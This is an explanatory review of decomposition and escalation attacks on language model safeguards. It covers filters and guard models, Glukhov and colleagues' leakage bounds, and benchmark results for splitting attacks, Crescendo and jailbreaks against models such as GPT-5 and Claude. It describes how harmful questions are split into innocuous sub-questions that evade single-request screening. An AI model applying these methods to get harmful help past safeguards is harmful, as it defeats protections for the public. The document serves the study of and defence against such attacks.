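# Task decomposition and multi-turn escalation attacks on language model safeguards

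## What safeguards check, and two ways to spread out a harmful request

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large language models that write software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs. Some of those abilities would also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, so the companies use safeguards. A safeguard is any measure against a model helping with harm, from training the model to refuse to banning a customer's account. Many safeguards rely on single-request screening, which judges one prompt or one answer without considering what came before it or what the same person asked elsewhere.

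Two kinds of misuse try to get past safeguards by spreading out a harmful request. In a decomposition attack, a person splits a harmful goal into subtasks that each look harmless, then combines the results. In an escalation attack, a person moves one conversation in small steps toward content that the model would refuse if asked for it directly. Escalation is a form of jailbreak, which is any input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. The term fits decomposition less well, because the model may never produce anything its safeguards should have stopped.

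A quiz can stand in for the harmful case. Suppose a model runs a quiz in which contestants have to name a city, and the answer is Vienna. The model may give hints but not name the city. It refuses a contestant who asks for the name, but one who asks for hints can learn that the city is a national capital, that it lies on the Danube and that German is the official language of its country. Each hint fits dozens of cities, but only Vienna fits all three.

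### What each layer reads

Developers use several safeguards at once, a strategy called defence-in-depth, because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes that another slice can cover. This works only if the holes are in different places. Safeguards that read the same narrow piece of text will probably miss the same things, so it matters what text each one receives.

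Refusal training is the layer inside the model. The developer trains the model on examples of requests to decline, and often on attacks too, so that it refuses such requests on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes this kind of training for biological, chemical and cyber topics. OpenAI tested the model, without its other production safeguards, on prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On high-risk biology prompts, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol 5.8%, though the comparison puts Sol at a disadvantage because the attacks were originally written to defeat models like it.

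When a model decides whether to refuse, it works from its context window, the text it can take into account when it produces an answer. In a chat, this is normally the whole conversation so far. A session is one continuous conversation or one run of an agent (a language model that uses tools in a loop to take actions). A new session starts with no record of earlier ones unless the company supplies one, as OpenAI does with some safety signals about self-harm and violence.

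A filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and it runs separately from the model. It can check the prompt before the model answers, the answer before the user gets it, or both. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) added two filter products to a model that already had refusal training. OpenAI's Moderation API can rate a prompt or an answer by itself, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 needs both.

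Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules, evaluated prompts and answers separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, some attacks succeeded because the harm was apparent only when the prompt and answer were read together. The company replaced the separate classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads each answer in the context of its input, and successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half. The new classifier needed 50% more computing power. Anthropic reduced the computing power needed for the whole system to about 1% of the model's own by using a lightweight check on the model's internal activations to screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones for further checking.

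A filter can send a request to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, which answered them. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

A guard model is a more flexible filter, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes both the policy and the content to classify as input, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the model. The content given to guard models varies. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), guard models receive the conversation along with the policy but are instructed to judge only the last message from the user or the model. In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that most guard models classify single prompts,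 answers or turns, and that even a guard that receives the full history doesn't consider how the turns relate in time.

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra have two tiers. A fast classifier scans the messages in every conversation for biological, chemical and cyber topics. It sends flagged messages to a reasoning model, which classifies each answer using the company's list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. In the quiz, a guard model with the policy "do not name the city" would correctly label "it lies on the Danube" as safe. Researchers often call all such systems monitors, meaning any second system that reads an interaction and flags or blocks it.

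Account enforcement is slower and acts on customers. When an account crosses a set risk threshold in OpenAI's monitoring, the company sends it to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then restrict the account, point the user to a programme for vetted researchers, or suspend or ban the account. Repeated attempts and "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes" both count as evidence. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it has also widened the context its monitors read for users it already rates as high-risk. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble at the level of the account, to catch behaviour that looks like a violation "only in aggregate" (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025).

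Of these layers, only account enforcement routinely looks beyond a single session, so it is the natural place for stateful defences, which keep a record of earlier requests and use it to judge new ones. But it can look back only as far as the records go, and some business customers do not want the AI company to keep any. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would require 30 days' retention of all traffic on its strongest models, partly to defend against attacks that "operate across many requests". In September it announced a different arrangement that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). That system entered public beta in November (Kovacs, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026).

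One person can also hold several accounts, and one business account can carry the traffic of thousands of end users. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier for each end user, which helps distinguish people who share an account. One person using several accounts is harder to handle, and OpenAI says the threats it plans for include users who combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools".

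### Telling the two attacks apart

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines decomposition as a user with a harmful intent *h* issuing a series of sub-requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that together accomplish *h*, though none does so alone. The benchmark's harmful tasks have three to thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven. In general, the sub-requests need not be made in one conversation, or even to one model. An escalation attack does need a single conversation, because each step builds on the ones before it.

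| Question | Decomposition attack | Escalation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is any single answer forbidden? | No, only the combination does harm | Yes, the answer at the end |
| Do the steps share a context window? | They may, but they need not | Yes |
| Do they go to the same model? | They may, but they need not | Yes |

In the quiz, a contestant using decomposition collects permitted hints, perhaps on different evenings or from different quizmasters, and works out the city from them. A contestant using escalation asks questions that get gradually closer to the answer over one long conversation, until the quizmaster reveals the city.

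Whether an attack produces a forbidden answer matters most for defence. A successful escalation attack leaves one somewhere in the transcript, so a good enough check could in principle find it. But the check may have to read more than the answer. Suppose a quizmaster must not identify a city. If the contestant lists three cities and the quizmaster replies "the second one", the reply breaks the rule without naming a city. Li and colleagues observe that in real jailbreaks, too, the user's message and the model's reply may each give too little evidence of a violation on its own.

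A decomposition attack splits a harmful request into parts whose answers are each allowed. A more accurate filter does not help, because the filter already judges each answer correctly. The provider could limit how many of these answers it gives, which would penalize honest users, or track which answers each user has received.

The kind of failure depends on whether the steps share a context window. Pramod and colleagues put all the sub-requests of a task into one agent run, so the model and any monitor that reads the whole run have the evidence available, and if they fail, it is because they didn't connect it. When the attacker spreads the same sub-requests over several sessions, no single session contains all the evidence. Good results on the one-session version are therefore weak evidence of good results on the multi-session version.

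The literature does not always separate decomposition from escalation clearly. Li and colleagues describe an adversary who spreads an objective across innocuous-looking messages and chooses each one based on the dialogue so far, which could be either attack. Crescendo, a well-known method, is clearly escalation. For unclear cases, the useful test is probably whether the model would have refused to give the final answer if asked for it outright.

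### How researchers score attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test tasks on which an attack achieves its goal. In Anthropic's tests of its first Constitutional Classifiers, the rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

An attack success rate means little without the rule for counting attempts. An attack that works once in twenty tries has a 5% success rate with one try per task, but about 40% with ten tries per task if a single success is enough and the tries are independent. OpenAI's test of multi-turn attacks on Astra accounts for this by reporting the defender's success as a function of the attacker's budget. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. This standard is demanding but sensible, since real attackers can usually try again.

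Recall and the false-positive rate measure the defence. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, so a monitor that flags 80 out of 100 harmful conversations has a recall of 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake, so flagging 100 out of 10,000 harmless conversations is a rate of 1%. A monitor that flags more readily catches more harm but also flags more innocent users. Anthropic calls the zone of mostly acceptable requests that its classifiers block as a precaution the "safety margin", and it set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

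In Anthropic's self-assessment method, the model rates the safety of the conversation after each of its own replies. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures use a stronger classifier's judgments as the reference, so harmful conversations that both missed do not lower the detection rates.

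Because misuse is rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and that a service handles a million. With the figures above, a monitor would flag 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so about one flag in fourteen would be correct. This is why Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%, rather than measures that depend on how common harm is in the test set. That limit is generous, since a monitor at 10% would raise nearly 100,000 false alarms on the same million conversations.

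Two false-positive rates are comparable only if they count the same thing over similar traffic. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of live use. If a session has twenty queries and the errors occur at random, that is about 1% of sessions. Test prompts that resemble harmful ones produce much higher rates. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), researchers ran 100 harmless prompts, matched to the study's harmful ones, through one safeguard at a time and counted every prompt that got no answer. The rate was 8% with simple text filters, all from the model's own refusals, and 26% with a guard model. With an added instruction that primed the model to refuse, the rate was 39%, and 86% on a second set of 400 prompts.

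Whether a test scores single requests or whole goals matters especially for decomposition attacks, which split a harmful goal into harmless requests. When a test scores single requests, it counts letting each part through as correct, so a filter can reach perfect recall with no false positives while the attacker gets every part. A useful test has to score the whole goal. It also has to measure misuse uplift, which is how much better the attacker does with the guarded model than without it, because an attacker with other good sources may not need the model's help at all.

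## Why harmless answers can add up to a harmful one

The idea that innocent steps can combine into a crime is older than language models. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics forbid robots to harm people, but in one of his stories several robots each do something that looks innocent to them and together poison someone. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) mention the story in *LLM Censorship*, a theoretical paper on the limits of language model filters.

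"LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?" models a filter as a rule with a set of permitted texts. The filter passes any text in the set unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. Sorting texts correctly is hard. No general procedure can work out what every possible program will do, so no filter can divide all code into safe and dangerous. But even a filter that made no mistakes would guarantee only that each text passing through it is permitted, and a user may be able to combine several permitted texts into a harmful one.

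In the study of language, the principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and how they fit together. A forbidden text can therefore consist entirely of permitted parts. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can look harmless, and someone who knows how they fit together could request them in separate sessions, so the assembled program would never pass through the filter. The researchers do not study filters that evaluate prompts and answers together, but they expect the same attack to work on those too.

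The argument also applies to cases that pose no danger. Every text consists of letters, and a useful model must be allowed to produce letters, so every useful model can supply the parts of every forbidden text. This is harmless because a user who wants to spell out a forbidden text letter by letter must already know the text, and so learns nothing from the model. The paper says its attack works only for a user who knows the structure of the text and which permitted requests will produce its parts, and that the danger needs to be assessed case by case.

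A user gains more from a ransomware function than from a letter of the alphabet, but the 2023 paper has no measure of that difference. In *Position*, the version that appeared at a machine learning conference in 2024, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues called for new definitions and a careful assessment of how severe the breaches would be.

### Forcing an answer and inferring one

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) propose a measure in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, which shares four authors with the earlier paper. They first distinguish two kinds of attacker.

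A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each input has a set of forbidden outputs, and the attacker and defender can both check whether an answer belongs to it. The attack succeeds if it does, and the model is secure if no input ever leads to a forbidden output. Jailbreaks fit this description, and so do escalation attacks, which end in a forbidden answer.

An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question and starts with some beliefs about what the answer is. The attacker asks the model other questions and updates those beliefs after each reply. None of the replies has to be forbidden, because the harm depends on how much closer the attacker ends up to the forbidden answer.

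A model can pass one standard and fail the other. In the quiz, a quizmaster who never says "Vienna" is perfectly secure against the first kind of attacker, even if every contestant works out the city. Conversely, a jailbreak that makes a model recite something the attacker already knew is a security failure, even though the attacker learns nothing. The inferential standard therefore accounts for a form of misuse uplift, unlike an ordinary attack success rate.

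To put a number on the attacker's progress, Glukhov and colleagues compare the attacker's belief in the correct forbidden answer before and after the exchange, with each belief written as a probability:

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and leakage is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The logarithm is a standard measure of information gained, but it depends only on the ratio of the two beliefs. If one attacker's belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's rises from 0.001 to 0.009, both become nine times as confident, and the logarithm is 2.2 in both cases. But the first attacker now more or less has the answer, while the second is still almost certain to pick a wrong one. Multiplying by p_after separates them, giving 1.98 nats for the first and 0.02 for the second. The leakage is zero if the exchange does not change the attacker's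 belief, and negative if the belief falls.

A quiz question shows how hints that each reveal little can together reveal the answer. Four national capitals lie on the Danube: Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade. The answer is Vienna, but a contestant who knows only that it is one of the four gives each a probability of 0.25. A hint that the country uses the euro leaves Vienna and Bratislava. The contestant's probability for Vienna doubles to 0.5, and the leakage is 0.5 × ln 2, or 0.35 nats. A hint that the city was once a capital of Austria-Hungary would instead leave Vienna and Budapest, and the leakage would again be 0.35 nats. A contestant who gets both hints is certain of the answer, and the leakage is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. This is twice the sum of the two separate leakages, because the second hint adds more once the contestant has the first. A filter that scored each hint by itself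 would miss half of what the contestant learned.

### A cap on every answer

To protect against such an attacker, Glukhov and colleagues propose that a safeguard guarantee a cap, written ε, on expected leakage. No query may leak more than ε about the forbidden answer, on average, across the replies that the safeguard might let through. The cap must hold for every set of starting beliefs about the answer that the provider has decided to consider for the attacker.

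Only belief in forbidden answers counts towards the cap. If an attacker becomes convinced of a harmless answer to a harmful question, the provider has no reason to mind. The cap doesn't use ordinary mutual information, the usual measure of how much one thing reveals about another, because a limit on that would treat any large gain in confidence as a failure of the defence, even confidence in a harmless answer.

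Ideally a provider would cap the leakage from a whole series of queries, but the number of possible combinations makes this very hard to check, and an attacker can put each query in a new session. So the authors cap the single query and prove what follows for a series of *k*:

expected leakage over *k* queries ≤ *k* × ε + dependence between the answers

The first part grows with every question. Ten queries under a cap of 0.1 may leak up to 1 nat between them.

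The dependence part covers answers that are informative only in combination. Suppose one quizmaster tells a contestant that the city is third on a shuffled list, and another reads out the list. Neither the position nor the list alone gives any clue to the city, but together they reveal it. Each quizmaster could satisfy a cap of zero, and the dependence term would account for the entire leak. The term is zero when the answers are independent of each other once the truth is fixed, or when the truth determines them completely. The truth determines both Danube hints, since anyone who knows that the city is Vienna can work them out.

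The Danube hints together leaked twice the sum of their separate leakages, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof averages over the replies the attacker might get. When a contestant asks whether the country uses the euro, the answer could be no, which would rule out Vienna and leak nothing in its favour. The two replies are equally likely, so the average leakage is half of 0.35, or 0.17 nats. A question about Austria-Hungary also leaks 0.17 on average, and the two questions together leak 0.35 on average. Leakage from independent questions therefore adds up on average, but it exceeds the sum in the run where the city is Vienna.

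A per-query cap on leakage stops guaranteeing anything after a few queries. With four options and no prior knowledge, an attacker who becomes certain of the answer has learned 1.39 nats. Under a cap of 0.1 nats, the theorem allows 14 independent queries to leak 1.4 nats, which is more than there is to learn. The guarantee actually ends sooner, because the cap applies to average leakage, and 1.39 nats is the leakage in a single run that ends in certainty. An attacker with no prior knowledge gives the forbidden answer a one-in-four chance, so they can expect to learn at most a quarter of 1.39 nats, or 0.35, about it. Four queries can leak up to 0.4 nats under the cap, so the guarantee is gone by then.

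The theorem also assumes that the questions are fixed in advance. Real attackers can read one answer before choosing the next question, and the attack that Glukhov and colleagues built for their own experiments does so. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, allow for this. They argue that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each response leaks, so doubling the leak halves the number of queries. Their formula can't be exactly right, since a single answer that gives the attacker everything they need ends the attack at once. But in tests on seven models, the measurements followed the predicted trend closely. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries, and those who also saw its reasoning needed a few dozen. The tests covered jailbreaks, the extraction of hidden instructions and the recovery of text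 that a model had been trained to forget. They support the general idea that leaks accumulate, but they don't test the theorem about decomposition.

### What the cap costs honest users

To cap leakage, a provider has to withhold or blur true answers, and honest users want true answers too.

The simplest safeguard that satisfies the cap is one Glukhov and colleagues adapt from survey research, where random responses protect people who answer sensitive questions. The provider passes on the model's real answer with a fixed probability and otherwise sends an empty or uninformative reply. That probability is the cap divided by the leakage of the most revealing query. If that query would leak 1 nat and the cap is 0.1 nats, users get a real answer one time in ten.

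Honest users then get a tenth of the value they otherwise would wherever the provider applies the method, which isn't obviously a good trade. An attacker who asks the most revealing question ten times still has a 65% chance of getting at least one real answer, and this doesn't break the safeguard's cap, because the cap only limits averages.

The authors also prove a limit that applies to every safeguard with such a cap. They treat the honest user as someone who, like the attacker, wants to learn the answer to a question. What this user can learn from a reply is at most the sum of three quantities:

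- the cap itself;
- the uncertainty that would remain about the honest question for someone who already knew the attacker's answer;
- the amount by which the reply strengthens an attacker's belief in conclusions that are not forbidden.

The limit holds for every forbidden question on the provider's list, and it is strictest for the one closest to the honest user's question. No forbidden question is close to those of a person planning a holiday. Someone who knew how to make a weapon would still not know which hotel to book, so the remaining uncertainty is large and the limit has no practical effect. A vaccine researcher may be asking almost the same thing as an attacker, and then the remaining uncertainty is near zero. The researcher can learn little beyond the cap unless the reply also makes an attacker more confident of something harmless, which the authors think may be difficult to arrange.

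This is an upper limit on usefulness, so it doesn't show that any real safeguard would leave the holiday planner unaffected. But people whose work overlaps with dangerous subjects must lose the most.

### The parallel with data privacy

Researchers in data privacy ran into a similar problem about two decades earlier. People who wanted to share medical or commercial records used to remove names and other direct identifiers so that individuals couldn't be identified. Glukhov and colleagues recount that this failed because it ignored what someone could learn by combining pieces of data. The 2024 preprint of their paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, adds that a combination of attributes may be unique to one person, and that background information from other sources makes identification easier. A postcode, a date of birth and a sex each fit thousands of people, but the three together may fit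 only one. Anyone with a second list that includes names alongside these details can then link the record to its owner. Screening each request separately has the same flaw, because it ignores what someone can learn by combining a model's answers.

Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006, limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result, instead of sorting data into identifying and harmless. Data holders achieve this by adding a controlled amount of random noise. The guarantee doesn't depend on what else the recipient knows, and the data holder can track how privacy losses add up over successive releases. Glukhov and colleagues hope for the same kind of change in AI safety, from judging single outputs to limiting what an attacker can infer from all of them.

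The parallel with differential privacy helps explain the problem but is less useful for solving it. A statistician who wants a town's average income doesn't need any particular resident's income, so a little noise can hide each resident's income and barely change the average. But a weapon-maker and a vaccine researcher may want the same fact, and noise that hides it from one also hides it from the other. Differential privacy can protect individuals with little loss of accuracy when the data set is large. Nothing in the theory of leakage suggests that a model's answers could be protected with so little loss to legitimate users in the fields where providers need it.

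The comparison fits better when the secret belongs to one person. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies secrets in a model's context window, such as facts about a user. Even when a model correctly refused to reveal a secret, its harmless outputs carried some information about it. An adversary trained to exploit this recovered full Social Security numbers from agents running on two frontier models. The paper concludes that refusal training and output filters are not enough, and that information-theoretic guarantees may be necessary. This result is stronger evidence that small leaks add up in practice than any theorem. But a thief can use a Social Security number immediately, while most dangerous knowledge takes skill to apply.

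### How far the argument goes

The bounds describe worst cases, and the most revealing series of questions may be one that no attacker would think of. A provider that enforced the cap would have an upper limit on how much *k* queries could leak, but without enforcement the theorem gives no information about how much a model leaks to its actual users.

A harmful question may have no harmless subquestions that lead to its answer. Glukhov and colleagues found that some purely factual test questions probably had no useful subquestions, because nobody could reason their way to the answer. Harmless answers add up to a harmful one only when the harmful knowledge follows from harmless knowledge. How often that happens is still an open question, and it probably varies a lot between fields.

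The numbers also depend on what the provider assumes about the attacker's beliefs. Someone who starts with four equally likely options gains 1.39 nats by becoming certain of the correct one. A novice who starts by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.001 gains 6.9 nats, and an expert who is already 90% sure gains 0.11. By this measure the novice gains by far the most, but the novice is also least able to think of the right subquestions and fit the answers together, a limitation acknowledged in the 2023 paper. And the expert's small gain might be the detail that makes a weapon work.

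The measured leakage also depends on the starting belief. In the 2025 experiments, p_before is the probability a small language model assigns to the answer without help, but a human attacker also has search engines and textbooks. If a textbook would have taken the attacker from 0.25 to certainty anyway, the target model's answers leak 1.39 nats by the paper's method and nothing by a more realistic one. Estimating misuse uplift requires the realistic baseline, which the formula can use once someone has measured it.

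The theory also does not show that leaked information causes harm. The experiments use multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, and according to the paper, domain experts did not consider the questions explicitly dangerous. Choosing the right option out of four is much easier than building a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practice. In the theory, a nat of information about a trivial detail counts the same as a nat about the critical step, unless the provider sets different caps for the two questions.

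No provider could apply the cap as written with what is available today. It would need a list of every forbidden question with all its acceptable answers, a description of the plausible attackers, and a way to find the most revealing query among all possible ones. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, could lead to such a safeguard, but only if researchers develop versions with guarantees.

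These objections weaken the numbers more than the basic point. If each answer may carry a little information about something forbidden, limiting the information in each answer does not limit the total. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a related result, that agents that are provably safe on their own can still behave unsafely as a group.

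### What memory would change

The cap applies to single queries because the safeguard in the theorem has no access to earlier ones. A provider that kept a record of earlier queries could set one limit for the whole series. It would count each answer toward the user's total and become stricter as the total approached the limit.

Tracking leakage across queries would help honest users. Suppose the provider wants to keep the total leakage from ten queries below 1 nat. Without memory of earlier queries, it has to keep every answer below 0.1 nats, which may make all ten useless. With memory, it can give one full answer that leaks 0.9 nats, provided the other nine together leak less than 0.1. Many honest users have only one sensitive question, so a leakage budget would often not restrict them.

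Memory would also protect against answers that are harmless alone but revealing together. A quizmaster who remembers giving out the city's position on the list can decline to read out the list, and one who remembers mentioning the euro can refuse to discuss Austria-Hungary.

But a budget for sensitive information is usually tied to an account, and an account is not always one person. Two people who use separate accounts and share the answers get two budgets, while a hundred people who share one account get one. Remembering past answers also doesn't help a vaccine researcher with many sensitive questions, who uses up the budget as fast as an attacker would because the same answers give both of them the same information. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formal approach to reach a similar conclusion, that memory helps only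 as far as the provider can tell which requests belong together, and that beyond that point more protection means blocking more honest requests.

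## Splitting a forbidden question into many permitted ones

The leakage bounds describe the most that a series of harmless answers could reveal. Researchers measure what an attacker learns in practice by automating the decomposition attack and running it on test questions with known answers.

In general, these automated attacks give the forbidden question to a model with few or no safeguards, which writes several narrower questions that might help answer it. The guarded model answers each one in a separate context, so it sees neither the forbidden question nor its own earlier answers. The attacker's model then uses the collected answers to answer the forbidden question.

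The attacker's model is usually much weaker than the guarded one, which makes the result easier to interpret. If the weak model answers a question incorrectly by itself but correctly after the attack, the improvement probably came from the guarded model's answers.

### The 2024 experiment

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues tested the attack on models from 2024, which developers have since replaced. They took multiple-choice questions from a public test set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and kept only those that at least one of two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, labelled unsafe. This left 126 questions on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on cyber topics.

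The same two guard models then protected the target model. They checked each incoming question alone and then with its answer, while a third filter checked the question for signs of a jailbreak. If any of the three flagged a problem, the attacker received nothing. The target models were versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 70 billion parameters or slightly more, and the attacker used one of three much smaller models.

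For comparison, the researchers ran PAIR, a standard jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to another model's replies. They adapted it so they could score both attacks by how much the attacker learned. Each attack could use at most six messages per question.

On average, splitting gave the attacker more information than PAIR and corrected more of its initially wrong answers. It also set off the filters less often. Splitting still worked against a version of Llama with stronger refusal training and against one that the researchers had put through unlearning. Unlearning had cut Llama's score on WMDP from 66% to 37.5%, so the model had lost much of its ability to answer the test questions directly, but it had apparently kept the more general knowledge that the sub-questions drew on. The researchers did not have the resources to tune the unlearning, so a better version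 might have given more protection.

The attack often failed because the small model wrote a sub-question that nobody could answer without seeing the original question. The comparison with PAIR calls for some caution because PAIR had six queries here, compared with the "twenty queries" in the paper that introduced it.

### Building a test that measures uplift

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) argues that most test questions, including those in WMDP, are unsuitable for measuring misuse. Strong guarded models must refuse a suitable question, because an attacker who can get the answer by asking directly has no reason to split the question up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions. The question must also be too hard for weak models, or the attacker would not need the guarded one. A strong model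 without safeguards must be able to answer it, since otherwise a failed attack might only mean that the question was too difficult.

These conditions follow from how Brown and colleagues calculate misuse uplift. For a set of harmful tasks *T*, they compare the share that the attacker completes using the guarded model with the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone:

uplift(*T*) = r_attack(*T*) − r_weak(*T*)

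If the weak model can already do 80% of the tasks, even a perfect attack has an uplift of only 20 points. Nearly the whole scale is available to measure what the guarded model adds when the weak model does no better than guessing.

To build the test, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones, and it complied thousands of times. They started with 4,800 candidates and kept the 4,042 on which three strong models agreed about the answer. Claude refused 1,227 of those. The researchers then discarded every question that weaker models could answer with any regularity, which left 50 biology questions. (An appendix gives a larger total of 7,500 candidates in three rounds, with 57 survivors, of which the researchers removed seven for being too similar to others. Either way, about 1% survived.)

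The new questions seem to require real knowledge of biology. Across ten models, scores on them had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's own biology questions. But the answer key is only what the three strong models agreed on, and they could all be wrong about the same question.

### Results by model

The table shows the percentage of the 50 biology questions that each attack answered correctly. Each attack could call the guarded model up to twelve times per question, and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. The attacker's model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Crescendo, an escalation attack, has its own column and is also counted among the jailbreaks. The last column shows Brown and colleagues' improved version of splitting.

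| Guarded model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Best jailbreak | Splitting | Splitting, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20.7 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 65.3 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
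| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |

GPT-5 shows the largest gap between the attacks. It scored 1.3% when asked directly, because it refused almost everything, and 13.0% under Crescendo. Splitting raised the score to 45.3%, and the improved version of splitting raised it to 50.6%.

The uplift is much smaller than the jump from 1.3% to 50.6%. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, and the weak model did about that well alone. Splitting added 20 to 26 points to that baseline. Crescendo added nothing, because attackers who relied on it scored below chance. Even the figure for splitting may be too high, because the weak model scored between 28% and 33% when it answered sub-questions without a guarded model's help.

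Jailbreaks worked better than splitting on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. On the two Claude models, the improved version of splitting only about matched the best jailbreak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly every direct question, but a good jailbreak got past its refusals, so an attacker gained nothing by splitting. Splitting seems to matter most against models like GPT-5, which resist both direct requests and jailbreaks. If so, it will become more important as developers get better at stopping jailbreaks.

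Refusal training still had some effect on the sub-questions. Although these were supposed to look harmless, GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. With only 50 test questions, a different selection could easily have moved any score by several points. That could account for the difference between the two versions of splitting, but not for the gap between splitting and jailbreaks on GPT-5.

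### Checking where the gain comes from

Breaking a problem into steps can help a model reason, so an attack that does this might raise scores without getting around any safeguard. Brown and colleagues tested this possibility with ordinary WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 does not refuse. Splitting these questions lowered the score compared with asking them directly, so an attacker has reason to split a question only when the model refuses the direct version. Some information is probably lost when a weaker model chooses what to ask and interprets the answers.

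Brown and colleagues argue that this result makes WMDP a poor test of decomposition attacks, and they criticise the 2024 experiment for using it. The criticism is slightly unfair, because that experiment's filters would have blocked every test question. But few providers would want filters that block questions Claude readily answers.

A more serious limitation of the 2025 results is that the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, is small, and a real attacker could download a better one. When Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B got 73% of the questions right both alone and with help from GPT-5, though help from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its score to 85%. Qwen2.5-72B went from 68% alone to 78% with GPT-5 and 88% with Gemini. The uplift was larger for Llama 3.1 405B, which rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5, but Llama refused some questions itself, which lowered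 its starting score.

The result for Qwen3 may understate the uplift. A Qwen3 model was one of the three whose agreement decided the correct answers, so the answer key is probably biased towards it. Still, uplift also depends on the model used for comparison, so it can fall to zero without any change in the guarded model. Brown and colleagues note that open-weight models have trailed the best proprietary ones by at least six months and that the gap is closing. They argue that a provider's model could still help through greater speed or better tools, which a multiple-choice test does not measure.

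Uplift was also smaller on 15 cybersecurity questions made the same way, partly because the guarded models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

### What a filter can tell from one question

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a filter could recognise the attacker's sub-questions one at a time. The harmful examples were sub-questions written from the 50 refused biology questions and their cyber counterparts, and the harmless ones were written in the same way from WMDP questions, which strong models answer.

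They measured the result with AUC, the area under the curve. A filter gives each prompt a suspicion score, and the provider blocks prompts that score above a chosen threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A filter that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has 1.

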